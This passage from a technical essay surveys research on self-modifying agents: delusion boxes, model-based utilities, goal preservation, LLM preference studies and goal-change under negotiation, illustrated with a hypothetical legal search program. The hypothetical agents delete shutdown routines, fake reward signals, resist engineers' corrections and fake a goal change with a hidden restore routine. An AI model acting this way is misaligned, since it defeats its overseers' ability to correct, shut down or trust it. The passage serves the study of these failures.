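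This problem can arise even if the agent never calculates module values. Arbital points out that optimising for an outcome can also change an internal property that affects that outcome, even if the system has no explicit model of the connection. If the firm kept whichever version answered the most searches in a year, it would tend to select versions that ignored the shutdown command.

### Treating code and goals as possible mistakes

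The agent in this example trusts its utility function completely and judges all its other code by it. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) proposed that an AI should instead treat every part of itself, including its goals, as the result of what its programmers were trying to do, and therefore as possibly mistaken. Yudkowsky called this "causal validity semantics".

A programmer has an intention, turns it into a design and writes the code, which then produces behaviour. Errors can enter at any step. Yudkowsky compares them to a stray "q" that appears after the "r" while an AI is typing "friendly". The AI should delete the "q" unless it has a specific reason to think the new spelling is better. The stray letter is an "extraneous cause", something that came between the plan and the result. Other extraneous causes include typos in the AI's source code, bugs, designs that don't do what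 the programmer had pictured, and bits flipped by radiation.

The principle behind this is that "effects cannot have greater validity than their causes". If a number in the utility function is there because of a typo, it is no more valid than the typo. An ordinary expected-utility agent would keep maximising the function with the wrong number in it, and might resist attempts to correct the error.

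This changes how the search program would see its shutdown routine. The same engineers wrote the routine and the utility function, so the existence of the routine is evidence that the function leaves something out. In expected-utility terms, let *q* be the probability that the engineers meant the program to count leaks as well as searches. The routine is worth 2,000 if they did and −3,000 if they didn't, so its expected value is

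*2,000q − 3,000(1 − q) = 5,000q − 3,000*

which is positive when *q* is above 60%. Engineers who only cared about the number of searches would hardly have written a shutdown routine, so *q* should be well above that.

Yudkowsky also considered letting a programmer mark a rule as an "anchor", meaning that she believes it is right but isn't sure she knows all the reasons. Suppose an engineer tells the search program to keep its backups because auditors require them, and the auditors later drop the requirement. A program given only the stated reason would delete the backups. With an anchor, it would look for another valid reason to keep them, and might discover that disks fail. Anchors are only evidence, so if the engineers anchored everything, the program could reasonably conclude that they were nervous and give each anchor less weight.

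The proposal deals well with accidents and omissions, but it works only for an agent that already cares what its designers intended. Yudkowsky concedes that the causal link between people and an AI does not prove that the AI should follow human purposes. A program that cared only about the number of searches could understand exactly why the engineers wrote the shutdown routine and still value it at −3,000. It would also assign a negative module value to any code that made it defer to their intentions. If deference were just another module, the agent would have reason to delete it, so deference has to be part of the agent's top-level utility or of how the agent interprets that utility.

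The principle also has no natural starting point. If every valid purpose needs a valid cause, the search program's purpose depends on the engineers' purposes, which depend on their upbringing and eventually on evolution. At some point before life on Earth, there were no purposes, so the first valid purpose must have had a cause that was not valid. Yudkowsky saw this flaw and answered that a rule that invalidates everything also invalidates itself, and so gives no reason to discard every purpose. He admitted that he was "still slightly shaky on this part".

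A more practical difficulty is deciding which intention counts. Yudkowsky says a programmer's errors of thought are extraneous causes too. When the AI has no other guidance, it should make the decision its programmers would make, or the one a "normative" human (roughly, someone who reasons without such errors) would ask for. Suppose an engineer sees a warning about leaked files and orders the search program to shut down. The program classifies the warning as a false alarm and predicts that the engineer would agree if she had time to look into it. By the same reasoning that let it correct a typo, it could treat her command as a mistake and keep running.

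So under the proposal, the program and the engineers no longer disagree about whether leaks matter, but they may disagree about what the engineers want. This is an improvement, because the program now has a reason to ask them and could revise its view when they answer. If its only objective were the number of searches, nothing they said about their intentions would change what it did. But the engineers still couldn't rely on the shutdown routine if the program had misunderstood them.

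Yudkowsky proposed a separate device, the ethical injunction, for cases like this, in which an AI's argument for breaking a rule is more likely to be a sign of a fault in the AI than in the rule. An injunction could require the search program to obey the shutdown command even when it is confident that the engineer is wrong. In the false alarm, the firm would lose a few thousand searches as a result.

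## What do an agent's internal utilities refer to?

So far, the search program's utility function has assigned numbers to outcomes such as a year of fast searches or a lost index. But the program receives only clicks, timings and log entries, not the outcomes themselves, so its designers have to decide what the function takes as input.

Suppose the program shows a button marked "I found it" after every search. The firm could attach utility in three places.

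| Utility attaches to | In the search program | How to raise it without helping a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| A reward signal, a number that arrives from outside | Users report satisfaction: each click sends the program a 1 | Send the 1 without a click |
| The history of observations | The log shows satisfaction: lawyers rarely repeat a search | Delete the repeated searches from the log |
| A quantity in the program's model of the world | Users found what they needed | Change what the lawyers think they need |

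The three often agree, but a lawyer may click the button out of habit. If a lawyer gives up and phones a colleague, the log will contain no repeated searches even though the search failed.

In the usual notation, a history *h* is the sequence of actions and observations *a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ*. With a reward signal, the utility is *u(h) = rₜ*, where *rₜ* is the latest reward. A utility based on observations is *u(h) = g(o₁, …, oₜ)*, where *g* is a function the designers choose.

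### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what an agent would do if it could alter its own observations. Their agents are variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. No computer could run AIXI, but it is useful for working out what an ideal agent would do.

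A "delusion box" sits between the agent and the rest of the environment and applies a function *d* to each observation before the agent receives it. At first *d* changes nothing, but the agent can rewrite it as part of any action. Letting the search program write to its own log would have a similar effect.

An agent that maximises reward will set the box to produce the highest possible reward, 1, at every step. Let *p* be the agent's probability that the box exists and *r̄* the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least *p*. Leaving it alone is worth at most *p r̄* + (1 − *p*), even if the agent would get full reward whenever there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

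*p > 1 / (2 − r̄)*

If honest work earns 0.8 on average, the threshold is about 83%. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent can explore until it is as sure as it needs to be.

They argue that two other agents would use the box too. A goal-seeking agent gets its utility when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and it prefers to get there sooner, so it makes the box produce the shortest sequence of observations that counts as reaching the goal. A prediction-seeking agent makes the box produce something easy to predict. Both agents lose information about the world because they replace their observations, whereas the reward-maximising agent only needs to alter the reward.

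The exception is an agent that seeks knowledge. It prefers observations that rule out more possible environments, and observations it wrote itself rule out very few. Ring and Orseau conclude that it would not consistently use the box. Such an agent does not help the law firm, because it has no particular reason to look for documents.

Ring and Orseau present most of these results as arguments rather than full proofs. They also note that the Gödel machine, which requires a proof before each rewrite, would not prevent the agent from using the box. If utility is the reward signal, a rewrite that fakes the signal does raise expected utility.

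The box matters even more when something else can change the agent's code. Once the agent has permanently set its reward to 1, it can lose reward only if someone replaces the code that keeps it there. Ring and Orseau argue that, under simplified conditions, the best reward-maximising agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to preserve its original code. Such a search program would fake its clicks and resist every update.

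### Computing utility from a model

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that the agent calculate utility in two steps. It first infers a model of its environment from its history, choosing the program *q* that makes

*P(h | q) × 2^(−|q|)*

as large as possible, where |*q*| is the length of *q*. This favours models that explain the history well and are short. The agent then computes utility from the variables inside the model:

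*u(h) = the sum of P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z) over the possible internal histories z*

Here *z* is one possible history of the model's hidden variables. The agent can't observe these variables, so it weights each history by its probability.

Forging the log no longer helps the program, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that, under the program's model, lawyers find the document they need in 70% of searches. They click "I found it" 90% of the time when they have found it and 10% of the time when they haven't. A real click raises the probability that the lawyer found the document to about 95%. A forged click leaves it at 70%, because the history includes the program's actions and the model predicts that a forged click will appear whether or not the lawyer found the document.

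Real clicks also help the program decide what to do next. Suppose it can offer a second, broader search that succeeds half the time when the first fails but takes 0.1 units of the lawyer's time. Finding the document is worth 1.

| Policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Forge the clicks and never offer a second search | 0.70 |
| Forge the clicks and always offer one | 0.75 |
| Read the real clicks and offer one only when the lawyer doesn't click | 0.80 |

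One of Hibbard's own examples is similar. The agent can directly observe a true-or-false variable that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a random one. The agent scores 1 for each correct prediction of the next value, so it can average 0.875 by being right on three steps out of four and guessing on the other. If it keeps overwriting its observations, it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5.

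The agent in that example can discover that the variable differs from its observation of it. If it overwrites the observation for only a step or two, the old value then returns, so something else must have stored it. The search program might never get such evidence. If clicks and successful searches had always coincided in its history, the shortest model might have one variable for both, and "users found what they needed" would then refer to the clicks.

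Hibbard's proposal also assumes that the agent can match a description from its designers, such as "the lawyer found the document", to something in its model. The designers have to use a description because they don't know what variables the agent will learn. If the agent can't find a match, it either fails or keeps looking. Designers with no prior knowledge of the environment could not write a suitable description. Hibbard thinks designers know enough about the physical world for the method to work there, but he supports this with two examples rather than a general proof. The examples also require some randomness in the environment, because an agent with an accurate model of a fully predictable environment would not need further observations and so would have no reason to protect them.

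The agent's model must also be accurate. Hibbard's short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013) gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. He considers such failures much simpler than self-delusion, which is fair, but an agent that edits its own code could introduce an error into its model without noticing.

Even a program with an accurate model could persuade lawyers to want documents that are easy to find. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, calls a related problem "corrupting the reward generator". He proposes a utility function that scores outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at another time. The firm could judge next year's searches by what its lawyers needed before the program began to influence them, but it would then have to decide which later changes of mind were legitimate.

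### When the old variables disappear

Defining utility in terms of a model's variables causes a problem when the agent adopts a better model. Suppose the search program's first model treats each document as a single file and assigns utility when a lawyer opens the right one. Its next model contains only passages, which may appear in several files. "The right file" is not a variable in the new model, so the old utility function has nothing to refer to.

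When an agent adopts a new model of the world, its utility function may refer to things or states that the new model doesn't contain. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis, an ontology being the set of things and states in a model. A utility function based on observations, such as clicks, avoids the crisis because the agent receives the same observations whichever model it uses. But de Blanc considered this approach unsatisfactory, since people care about changes in the world and an agent may manipulate the signal. Designers therefore face a trade-off, because observation-based utilities survive a change of model but fail when the agent has a delusion box, a device that lets it alter its own observations.

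De Blanc's method translates each state of the new model into the old one. Let *φ(s′ | s)* be the probability that the translation assigns to old state *s′* when the agent is in new state *s*. The utility of the new state is then

*U_new(s) = the sum of φ(s′ | s) × U_old(s′) over the old states s′*

The method looks for *φ* together with a translation in the other direction, so that each model can stand in for the other. If the agent translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same answer as the new model gives directly. The same should hold when starting from the old model, and both models should predict similar observations. De Blanc measures the mismatches with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, and searches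 for the translations with the smallest total.

His example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The agent then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best translation that the search found was almost exactly this:

| Cell in the new model | Cell in the old model | Utility if the old cells were worth 0, 2, 4 and 10 |
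|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 10 |

The utilities in the table are made up to illustrate the averaging. In de Blanc's example, the agent values only being at the right end, both before and after the translation.

He described the method as ad hoc. It covers only finite-state models that share the same possible actions and observations, and it takes too much computation for large models. Even in the corridor, the search found several different solutions, and the table shows the best of ten runs.

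The method also compares only the structure of the states and ignores their labels. That seems right for a corridor but riskier for the law firm. Suppose the new model distinguishes a lawyer who reads the relevant passage in the right file from one who opens the file but misses the passage. If both leave similar traces in the log, the method may translate both into "opened the right file" and give them the same utility. An engineer would say that the firm cared about files only because of what lawyers read in them, but the old model doesn't contain that reason. Hibbard's agent could instead match its original description to the new model. Whether it found the right passage would depend on how well the description captured the firm's purpose.

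### Fitting utilities to a language model's choices

Developers do not write a utility function of this kind into a language model. During training, they may score the model's answers with a separate reward model, but that does not show what valuations, if any, the trained network contains. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such valuations by asking models to choose between outcomes.

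The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which one each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. For most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they presented each pair in both orders.

The researchers then fitted a utility to each outcome. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they treated the utility of outcome *x* as a bell curve with mean *μ(x)* and variance *σ²(x)*. The predicted chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

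*Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )*

where *Φ* gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model should choose *x* about 76% of the time.

More capable models fitted this pattern better. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle like the one that kept the search program rewriting itself. Mazeika and colleagues also tested gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. As models became more capable, the utility their choices implied for a gamble came closer to the average utility of its outcomes. This also held when the model had to supply the probabilities itself, as when it compared a party's victory in an election with victories by individual candidates. The result is informative because the method sets the scale of utilities by how consistently a model chooses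 between outcomes, which does not force a gamble's utility to match that average.

The researchers found further signs that the models' utilities were structured. Larger models valued intermediate states roughly according to the outcomes those states were likely to lead to, and this pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. Simple linear formulas could also estimate an outcome's utility from the network's internal activity.

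When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time. That is well above chance if there are many paintings to choose from, but the fitted utilities did not predict almost 40% of the answers.

### Whether the choices stay the same

Numbers that describe a model's choice are not by themselves evidence that it has values. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model answers with a single token (a unit of text, here the label of an option), its selection rule is mathematically identical to a standard economic model of choice, with the score for each label serving as that label's utility. Any such model therefore has "utilities" for one question, and the important test is whether they stay consistent across questions. The models in that study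 rarely produced preference cycles (such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A), but the paper treats coherence about money and risk as separate from being unaffected by economically irrelevant details.

The order of the options is one such detail. Mazeika and colleagues found that on close questions GPT-4o tended to pick "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whichever outcome the letter stood for. They interpret this as the model's way of expressing indifference when it has to choose, and averaging over both orders made the fitted utilities more accurate. However, averaging would also turn a mere habit of picking "A" into an apparent tie. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), which gave 30 models choices between earlier and later rewards, reports severe order bias at some time horizons. It calls the bias catastrophic when fewer than 10% of question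 pairs get the same answer in both orders.

Rewording the questions seems to affect a model's utilities less than critics might expect. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the phrasing and labels, and placed the questions among software-engineering logs. They found that the utilities remained highly correlated, but they report these checks for only two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

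*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) examined how models compared countries on various traits. Changing the deployment context significantly shifted the models' choices in 37% of the tests, while paraphrasing the question did so in 10%. If this result carries over to programming, developers can't assume that utilities measured in a chat window also apply to a coding agent.

### Whether the choices affect behaviour

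In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they said they preferred. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the fits predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and incident reports, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Each comparison used two pieces of work on the same task, one written for an outcome the model had ranked high and one for an outcome it had ranked low. A panel of language models judged the two pieces without seeing the promised outcomes.

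| What differed between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort or no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The second shows that the models could do better work and that the judges could recognise it. Larger differences in utility didn't improve the work either, and promising to save 1,000 lives produced no better work than offering no prize. The models may not have believed in the sponsor. The work got worse when the promised outcome was harmful, so the promised outcome could affect quality, but training to avoid harmful requests might explain this without the models weighing utilities.

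Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models, and effort is only one way a preference could appear. They cite an earlier 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences did predict their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to questions to predict their choices in the final round of economic games, when the models no longer had to plan ahead. The predictions were off most consistently for the money the model itself received.

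There is better evidence that models have preferences among tasks. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the one they chose. The models tended to avoid tedious work and questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, and more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. A coding agent with similar tendencies might put off the dull work of testing whether backups restore correctly, even if it ranked a lost index as a terrible outcome when asked.

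### Testing for utilities in code edits

None of these results shows that a model uses stable utilities over outcomes when it edits code. Mazeika and colleagues placed their questions among software logs, but they compared answers with other answers rather than with the code a model wrote. A direct test could use the decision about the backup routine.

Researchers would first measure the coding agent's utilities in the setting where it edits code. Suppose these were 100 for a fast year, 98 for a year with backups and 0 for a lost index, as in the earlier example. They would then ask the agent to improve the program, without mentioning backups, and vary the annual disk failure rate given in the documentation. An agent that used those utilities would keep the backup routine when the rate was above 2% and delete it when the rate was lower. An agent that had only learned that good engineers keep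 backups would keep the routine at every rate. The instructions and tests would have to permit both versions, since otherwise the agent might only be choosing the version they required.

Even a switch at 2% could have another cause, so researchers would need to change the utilities and see whether the edits changed with them. The linear formulas that Mazeika and colleagues fitted show that a network contains information about its choices, but not that it uses this information to act. The same team retrained a small model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly on new questions from 73.2% to 90.6%. A similar experiment could retrain a coding agent to give more or less weight to losing an index, using only questions about outcomes, and then repeat the backup test. If the switching point moved as the new utilities predicted while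 the agent's general coding ability stayed the same, that would be much stronger evidence that the agent uses those utilities when it edits code.

The researchers would need a separate test to find out what the utilities referred to. They could offer the agent two rewrites, one that moves the "I found it" button to where lawyers often click by accident and another that finds more of the right documents but produces fewer clicks. Provided the agent understood what each rewrite would do, it would choose the first if its utilities referred to clicks and the second if they referred to whether lawyers found their documents.

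## Would an agent keep its objective when it rewrites itself?

Suppose the search program's utility function does refer to lawyers finding their documents. The program can edit its own code, so it could replace that function with one that counts clicks. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would protect their utility functions from such changes. The program has to judge the new function before adopting it, and it can only do so using its current one. A successor that pursued clicks would find fewer documents for lawyers, so the program would judge the change to be a mistake.

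*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist changed its goal to burning books, it would work against its original goal from then on. Because a change of goals affects everything an agent does afterwards, Omohundro expected agents to write out their goals, guard them, and study their own workings in detail before changing any code.

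The argument assumes that an agent predicts what its successor will do and scores the result with its current utility function. Some other ways of calculating the value of the future would lead an agent to change its goals.

### Choosing the next version

In 2012, Hibbard proved a formal version of Omohundro's argument in the paper that proposed model-based utility functions. He showed that his agent has an optimal policy that never modifies itself, where a policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history.

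Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, developed a more general treatment. At each step *t*, their agent chooses an ordinary action *ăₜ*, such as a chess move, and also chooses part of its next version. In the policy-modification model, it chooses the policy that will act at the next step:

*aₜ = (ăₜ, πₜ₊₁)*

In the utility-modification model, it chooses the next utility function, and the next version acts optimally according to that function:

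*aₜ = (ăₜ, uₜ₊₁)*

An agent that chooses to keep its current policy or utility function has not modified itself. The models let the agent make any modification at any time, which overstates what a real program could do. They also assume that the utility function and the environment respond only to the actions a modification leads to, not to the modification itself. Everitt and colleagues could have used a utility function that penalized all self-modification, but that would also have discouraged harmless rewrites that save computing time.

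### Three ways to value the future

Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and a discount factor *γ* below 1 makes later steps count for less. Let *h′* be the history after the agent acts and the environment responds, *E* the average over possible responses, and *V(h′, π)* the value of continuing from *h′* under policy *π*. The paper compares three kinds of agent.

| Agent | Value of action *aₜ* | Utility function that scores the future | Policy that the agent expects to act |
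|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | *E[uₜ₊₁(h′) + γV(h′, π)]* | Whichever one it will have at the time | Its current one |
| Ignorant | *E[uₜ(h′) + γV(h′, π)]* | Its current one | Its current one |
| Realistic | *E[uₜ(h′) + γV(h′, πₜ₊₁)]* | Its current one | The one it has just chosen |

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward at each step. Its utility function returns the latest reward. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that replaces this function with the constant 1.

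Invented figures show what each agent would do. With a discount factor of 0.9, earning *x* at every step is worth *x*/(1 − 0.9), or 10*x*, counted from the first step after the decision. Suppose honest play earns 0.6 a step, which is worth 6. After the command, the agent has no reason to play well, so suppose its play earns only 0.1 a step. That is worth 1 under the old utility function but 10 under the new one, which gives every step the maximum of 1.

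| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of setting it to 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Sets it to 1 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps it |

The ignorant agent's second 6 is an error. The agent scores the future with the right function, but calculates as if its current policy will keep choosing the moves. The new version will choose them and earn 0.1 a step.

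Everitt and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds in general. Their Theorem 14 shows that setting its utility to 1 is always optimal for a hedonistic agent, because this achieves the maximum possible value, 1/(1 − *γ*). Its ordinary actions can then be arbitrarily bad. In the worst case, the agent cares only about surviving to keep receiving its utility, and people may find it hard to stop the agent.

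Under Theorem 15, an ignorant agent assigns the same value to an action regardless of which version of itself it installs next. It therefore has no incentive to harm itself, but also none to avoid a harmful rewrite. Designers typically build this kind of agent when they treat it as separate from the world it acts on.

Theorem 16 states that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every later version will choose actions that are just as good, by the original utility function, as those the first policy would have chosen. If one version installed a successor that would choose a worse action after some observation, it would lower the expected value compared with keeping the original policy, because the model gives every observation some chance of occurring. The version that installed the successor therefore could not have been acting optimally. The same reasoning applies to each version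 in turn.

Hibbard had shown only that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. This is also true of the ignorant chess agent, because keeping its utility function has the highest value. But submitting the command has the same value, so another optimal policy submits it and ruins the agent's play. Hibbard avoided this problem by assuming that the agent modifies itself only when it strictly prefers to. Theorem 16 holds without this assumption because it covers all optimal policies, however they break ties.

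Everitt and colleagues call the realistic agent's good performance "nearly tautological" because they measure it by the same utility function that the agent maximises. The two results about faulty agents are probably more useful to designers. They show how easily a reasonable-looking formula can make an agent indifferent to its goals or give it an incentive to replace them.

### What the guarantee leaves out

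The realistic agent knows in advance what every modification will do. The search program would have to learn this, and it might delete a line that it thought was only a logging command but that also provided input to its utility function. Everitt and colleagues describe this kind of learning as an important next step for the theory.

The theorem protects the utility function but not its inputs, so an agent could still use a delusion box. For example, a realistic chess agent might alter the chess program so that losing positions earned a reward of 1.

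The theorem also applies when the original function is wrong. If the firm forgot to include confidentiality, a realistic search program would have reason to resist engineers who tried to add it, just as it had reason to delete its shutdown routine. If the engineers had planned to adjust the function gradually as the program learned what lawyers wanted, the program would have reason to switch that learning off. It might also stop trying unfamiliar search methods if it expected the trials to lower its utility, even though they might have corrected its beliefs about the world.

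### Small errors in choosing

The theorem also requires the agent to find the best action every time. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied an agent whose choice is worth up to *ε* less than the best one. If it can modify itself, its expected loss from step *t* onwards can be as large as

*min( ε / γᵗ⁻¹ , 1 / (1 − γ) )*

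The loss can grow exponentially because of discounting. A loss of *δ* at step *t* counts as only *γᵗ⁻¹δ* at step 1, so a very large loss can fall within the permitted error if it is far enough in the future. The loss stops growing only when the agent has lost all the utility it could lose. Setting *ε* to zero recovers Theorem 16, at least with probability 1.

Suppose each step is a day, the discount factor is 0.9 and *ε* is 0.1, which is 1% of the maximum value of 10. The search program could work perfectly for 44 days and then install a successor that never answers another search. Calculated on day 1, this plan reduces the value by 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097, which is less than *ε*, so the plan is acceptable even though the firm loses the full 10 on day 45.

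If the firm really cared so little about day 45, the plan would not harm it. But designers often discount the distant future because planning for it takes too much computation, and they still want the program to work then.

A program that never modified itself could contain the same 44-day plan. Tětek and colleagues compare the self-modifying agent with a fixed agent that stays within *ε* of the best choice in every situation. An agent that can rewrite itself may meet that standard on day 1 and then install successors that don't. An acceptance check could prevent this by requiring each successor to be within *ε* of the best, measured from its own first day, but this would be hard to carry out.

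Other errors do not grow in this way. An agent may have slightly wrong beliefs, a slightly wrong utility function or too steep a discount rate, but if it always makes the best choice by its own standards, it will reject any successor it judges to be worse. The most it can lose is therefore the same whether or not it can modify itself. That loss can still be large. With a discount factor of 0.9, a utility function that is wrong by up to 0.05 a step can reduce total discounted utility by 1 out of a possible 10. For beliefs that are wrong by up to 5 percentage points a step, the upper limit on the loss is about 6.2, and the true worst case is at least half of that.

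These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical agent would do so badly. They also assume that nobody can correct the agent, but engineers who noticed the failure on day 45 could restore the version from day 44.

### When others can see the utility function

Omohundro listed three exceptions to his argument. An agent might have a utility function that refers to itself, such as one that rewards the agent for storing a different function. It might delete part of a large utility function to save memory. It might also add a desire for revenge and show it to an opponent to deter an attack. Omohundro credits this last exception to Carl Shulman and found it the most interesting.

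Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, extend this last exception to promises, negotiation and blackmail. (The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.) They expect an agent to change its utility function mainly when the change would serve its current goals, the agent cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe the function.

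Suppose a publisher will let the search program use its archive of court judgments only if it trusts the program not to copy them. Under the program's objective function, access is worth 100 units and copying the archive would add 20. The publisher can read the program's code and foresees the copying, so it refuses access and the program gets 0. If the program rewrites its function to include a penalty of 50 for copying, then copying would lower its score. The publisher can see this change and grants access, so the program gets 100 by its original function.

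The program still judges the change by its present goals, as Omohundro said it would, but now the change serves those goals. Theorem 16 doesn't rule this out because it assumes that the environment cannot respond to a modification itself, and here the publisher does. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) mentions a similar case, in which an agent changes its goals so that it will always honour contracts.

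Such changes can backfire. Miller and colleagues describe two agents that must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that can show it would rather get nothing than less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but two such agents will both get nothing. An agent that makes itself unable to lie also loses the ability to keep a secret, because others will take its silence as bad news.

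The search program would do best by faking the change, because it would then get access to the archive and still copy it, for a total payoff of 120 units. It might install the penalty along with a hidden routine that later restores the old function. The publisher would look for such a routine, and so would the modified program, because restoring the old function would work against its new one. The possibility of faking makes a genuine change harder to prove and less valuable.

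A series of changes can also defeat the goal that motivated the first change. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, an agent that wants paperclips forms an alliance with one that wants thumbtacks, and both adopt a function that gives each product a weight of one half. They then meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Suppose war would leave 10 paperclips and 10 thumbtacks, while giving in would produce 40 thumbtacks and no paperclips. Under the shared function, war is worth 10 and giving in is worth 20, so both agents give in. The first agent ends up opposed to the paperclips it originally wanted, even though it approved each change.

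The agent could have protected itself by adding to the shared function a heavy penalty for any later change that its original function would reject. A perfectly realistic agent would have seen the need for this, but the agent in the example did not expect the third agent.

Miller and colleagues also predict that, in an extremely competitive world, surviving agents would replace almost all their original goals with whatever utility function best influenced others. This prediction assumes that agents have the same technology, die if they fall slightly behind and cannot coordinate. It is much more speculative than the case of a single promise.

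### Letting goals change slowly

A firm may not want its program's goals to stay fixed, since the firm's needs will change. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) proposes giving a system metagoals, which are goals about how its other goals may change. One kind steers the system towards stable goals, and another lets its goals evolve at a modest pace. Goertzel rejects the simpler idea of making some code unchangeable, because the rest of the system could learn to work around it or persuade people to change it.

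Goertzel treats each round of self-modification as a function *F* that turns one state of the system into the next. (He works with probability distributions over states, but single states show the idea.) *F* is a contraction if it always brings two states closer together:

*d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y)*, with *c* less than 1

where *d* is the distance between states. Repeated rounds then converge on a single state that *F* leaves unchanged.

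Suppose the search program gives a weight *w* to complete results and the rest to speed, and each rewrite changes *w* to 0.5*w* + 0.3. A program that starts at 0.9 moves to 0.75, then 0.675, and approaches 0.6. One that starts at 0.2 moves to 0.4, then 0.5, and also approaches 0.6. The goals become stable, but the final weight doesn't depend on the one the firm chose at the start. The firm would have to build the right weight into the rule for changing goals, and choosing that weight would be no easier than choosing the starting one.

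Limiting the speed of change has a different weakness, which is that small changes add up. If each rewrite may move the weight by at most 0.01, eighty rewrites can still take it from 0.9 to 0.1. A slow pace does give engineers time to notice the drift.

The system's present utility function must also give weight to its metagoal. Otherwise, by Omohundro's argument, the system would remove any code that let its present goals drift. Goertzel intends metagoals to be part of the system's motivation for much the same reason. He says that his proofs are only rough sketches and that the approach is unlikely to provide absolute guarantees.

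### Whether an AI would decline to improve itself

An agent that wants its successor to share its goals, but cannot ensure that it will, may be better off without one. Peter Salib, a law professor, makes this argument in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He argues that an AI considering a more capable successor has the usual reasons people have to worry about a more capable AI: it may have different goals, it may compete for resources, and nobody knows how to align it reliably.

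Copying the training objective would not solve the problem, because a trained system may pursue something that only correlated with reward during training. Salib cites an AI that earned rewards for opening chests with keys. In training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was useful. When researchers put the AI in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

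In Salib's main example, an AI trained to make paperclips has come to value bending metal. It trains a successor on the same objective. The successor discovers that casting paperclips is faster and comes to value casting. It makes more paperclips, but by the first AI's standards it wastes metal. The first AI can't simply copy its real goal into the successor, because that goal is spread through billions of parameters that nobody knows how to interpret.

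An AI that made exact copies of itself would avoid retraining, but if each copy wanted to do a task itself, such as bending metal, the copies would compete with one another. Salib considers faster hardware a safer improvement, though he thinks a large change in speed alone could alter what an AI pursues.

Salib expects AI to become able to recognise this risk first, then to improve itself, and then to align a successor, because most people can understand the risk, few can improve on the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI that recognised the risk would put off improving itself until it could align its successors. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, at least if the decision is up to the AI. If alignment turned out to be easier than improvement, AI would have no reason to wait, but people could probably solve alignment too.

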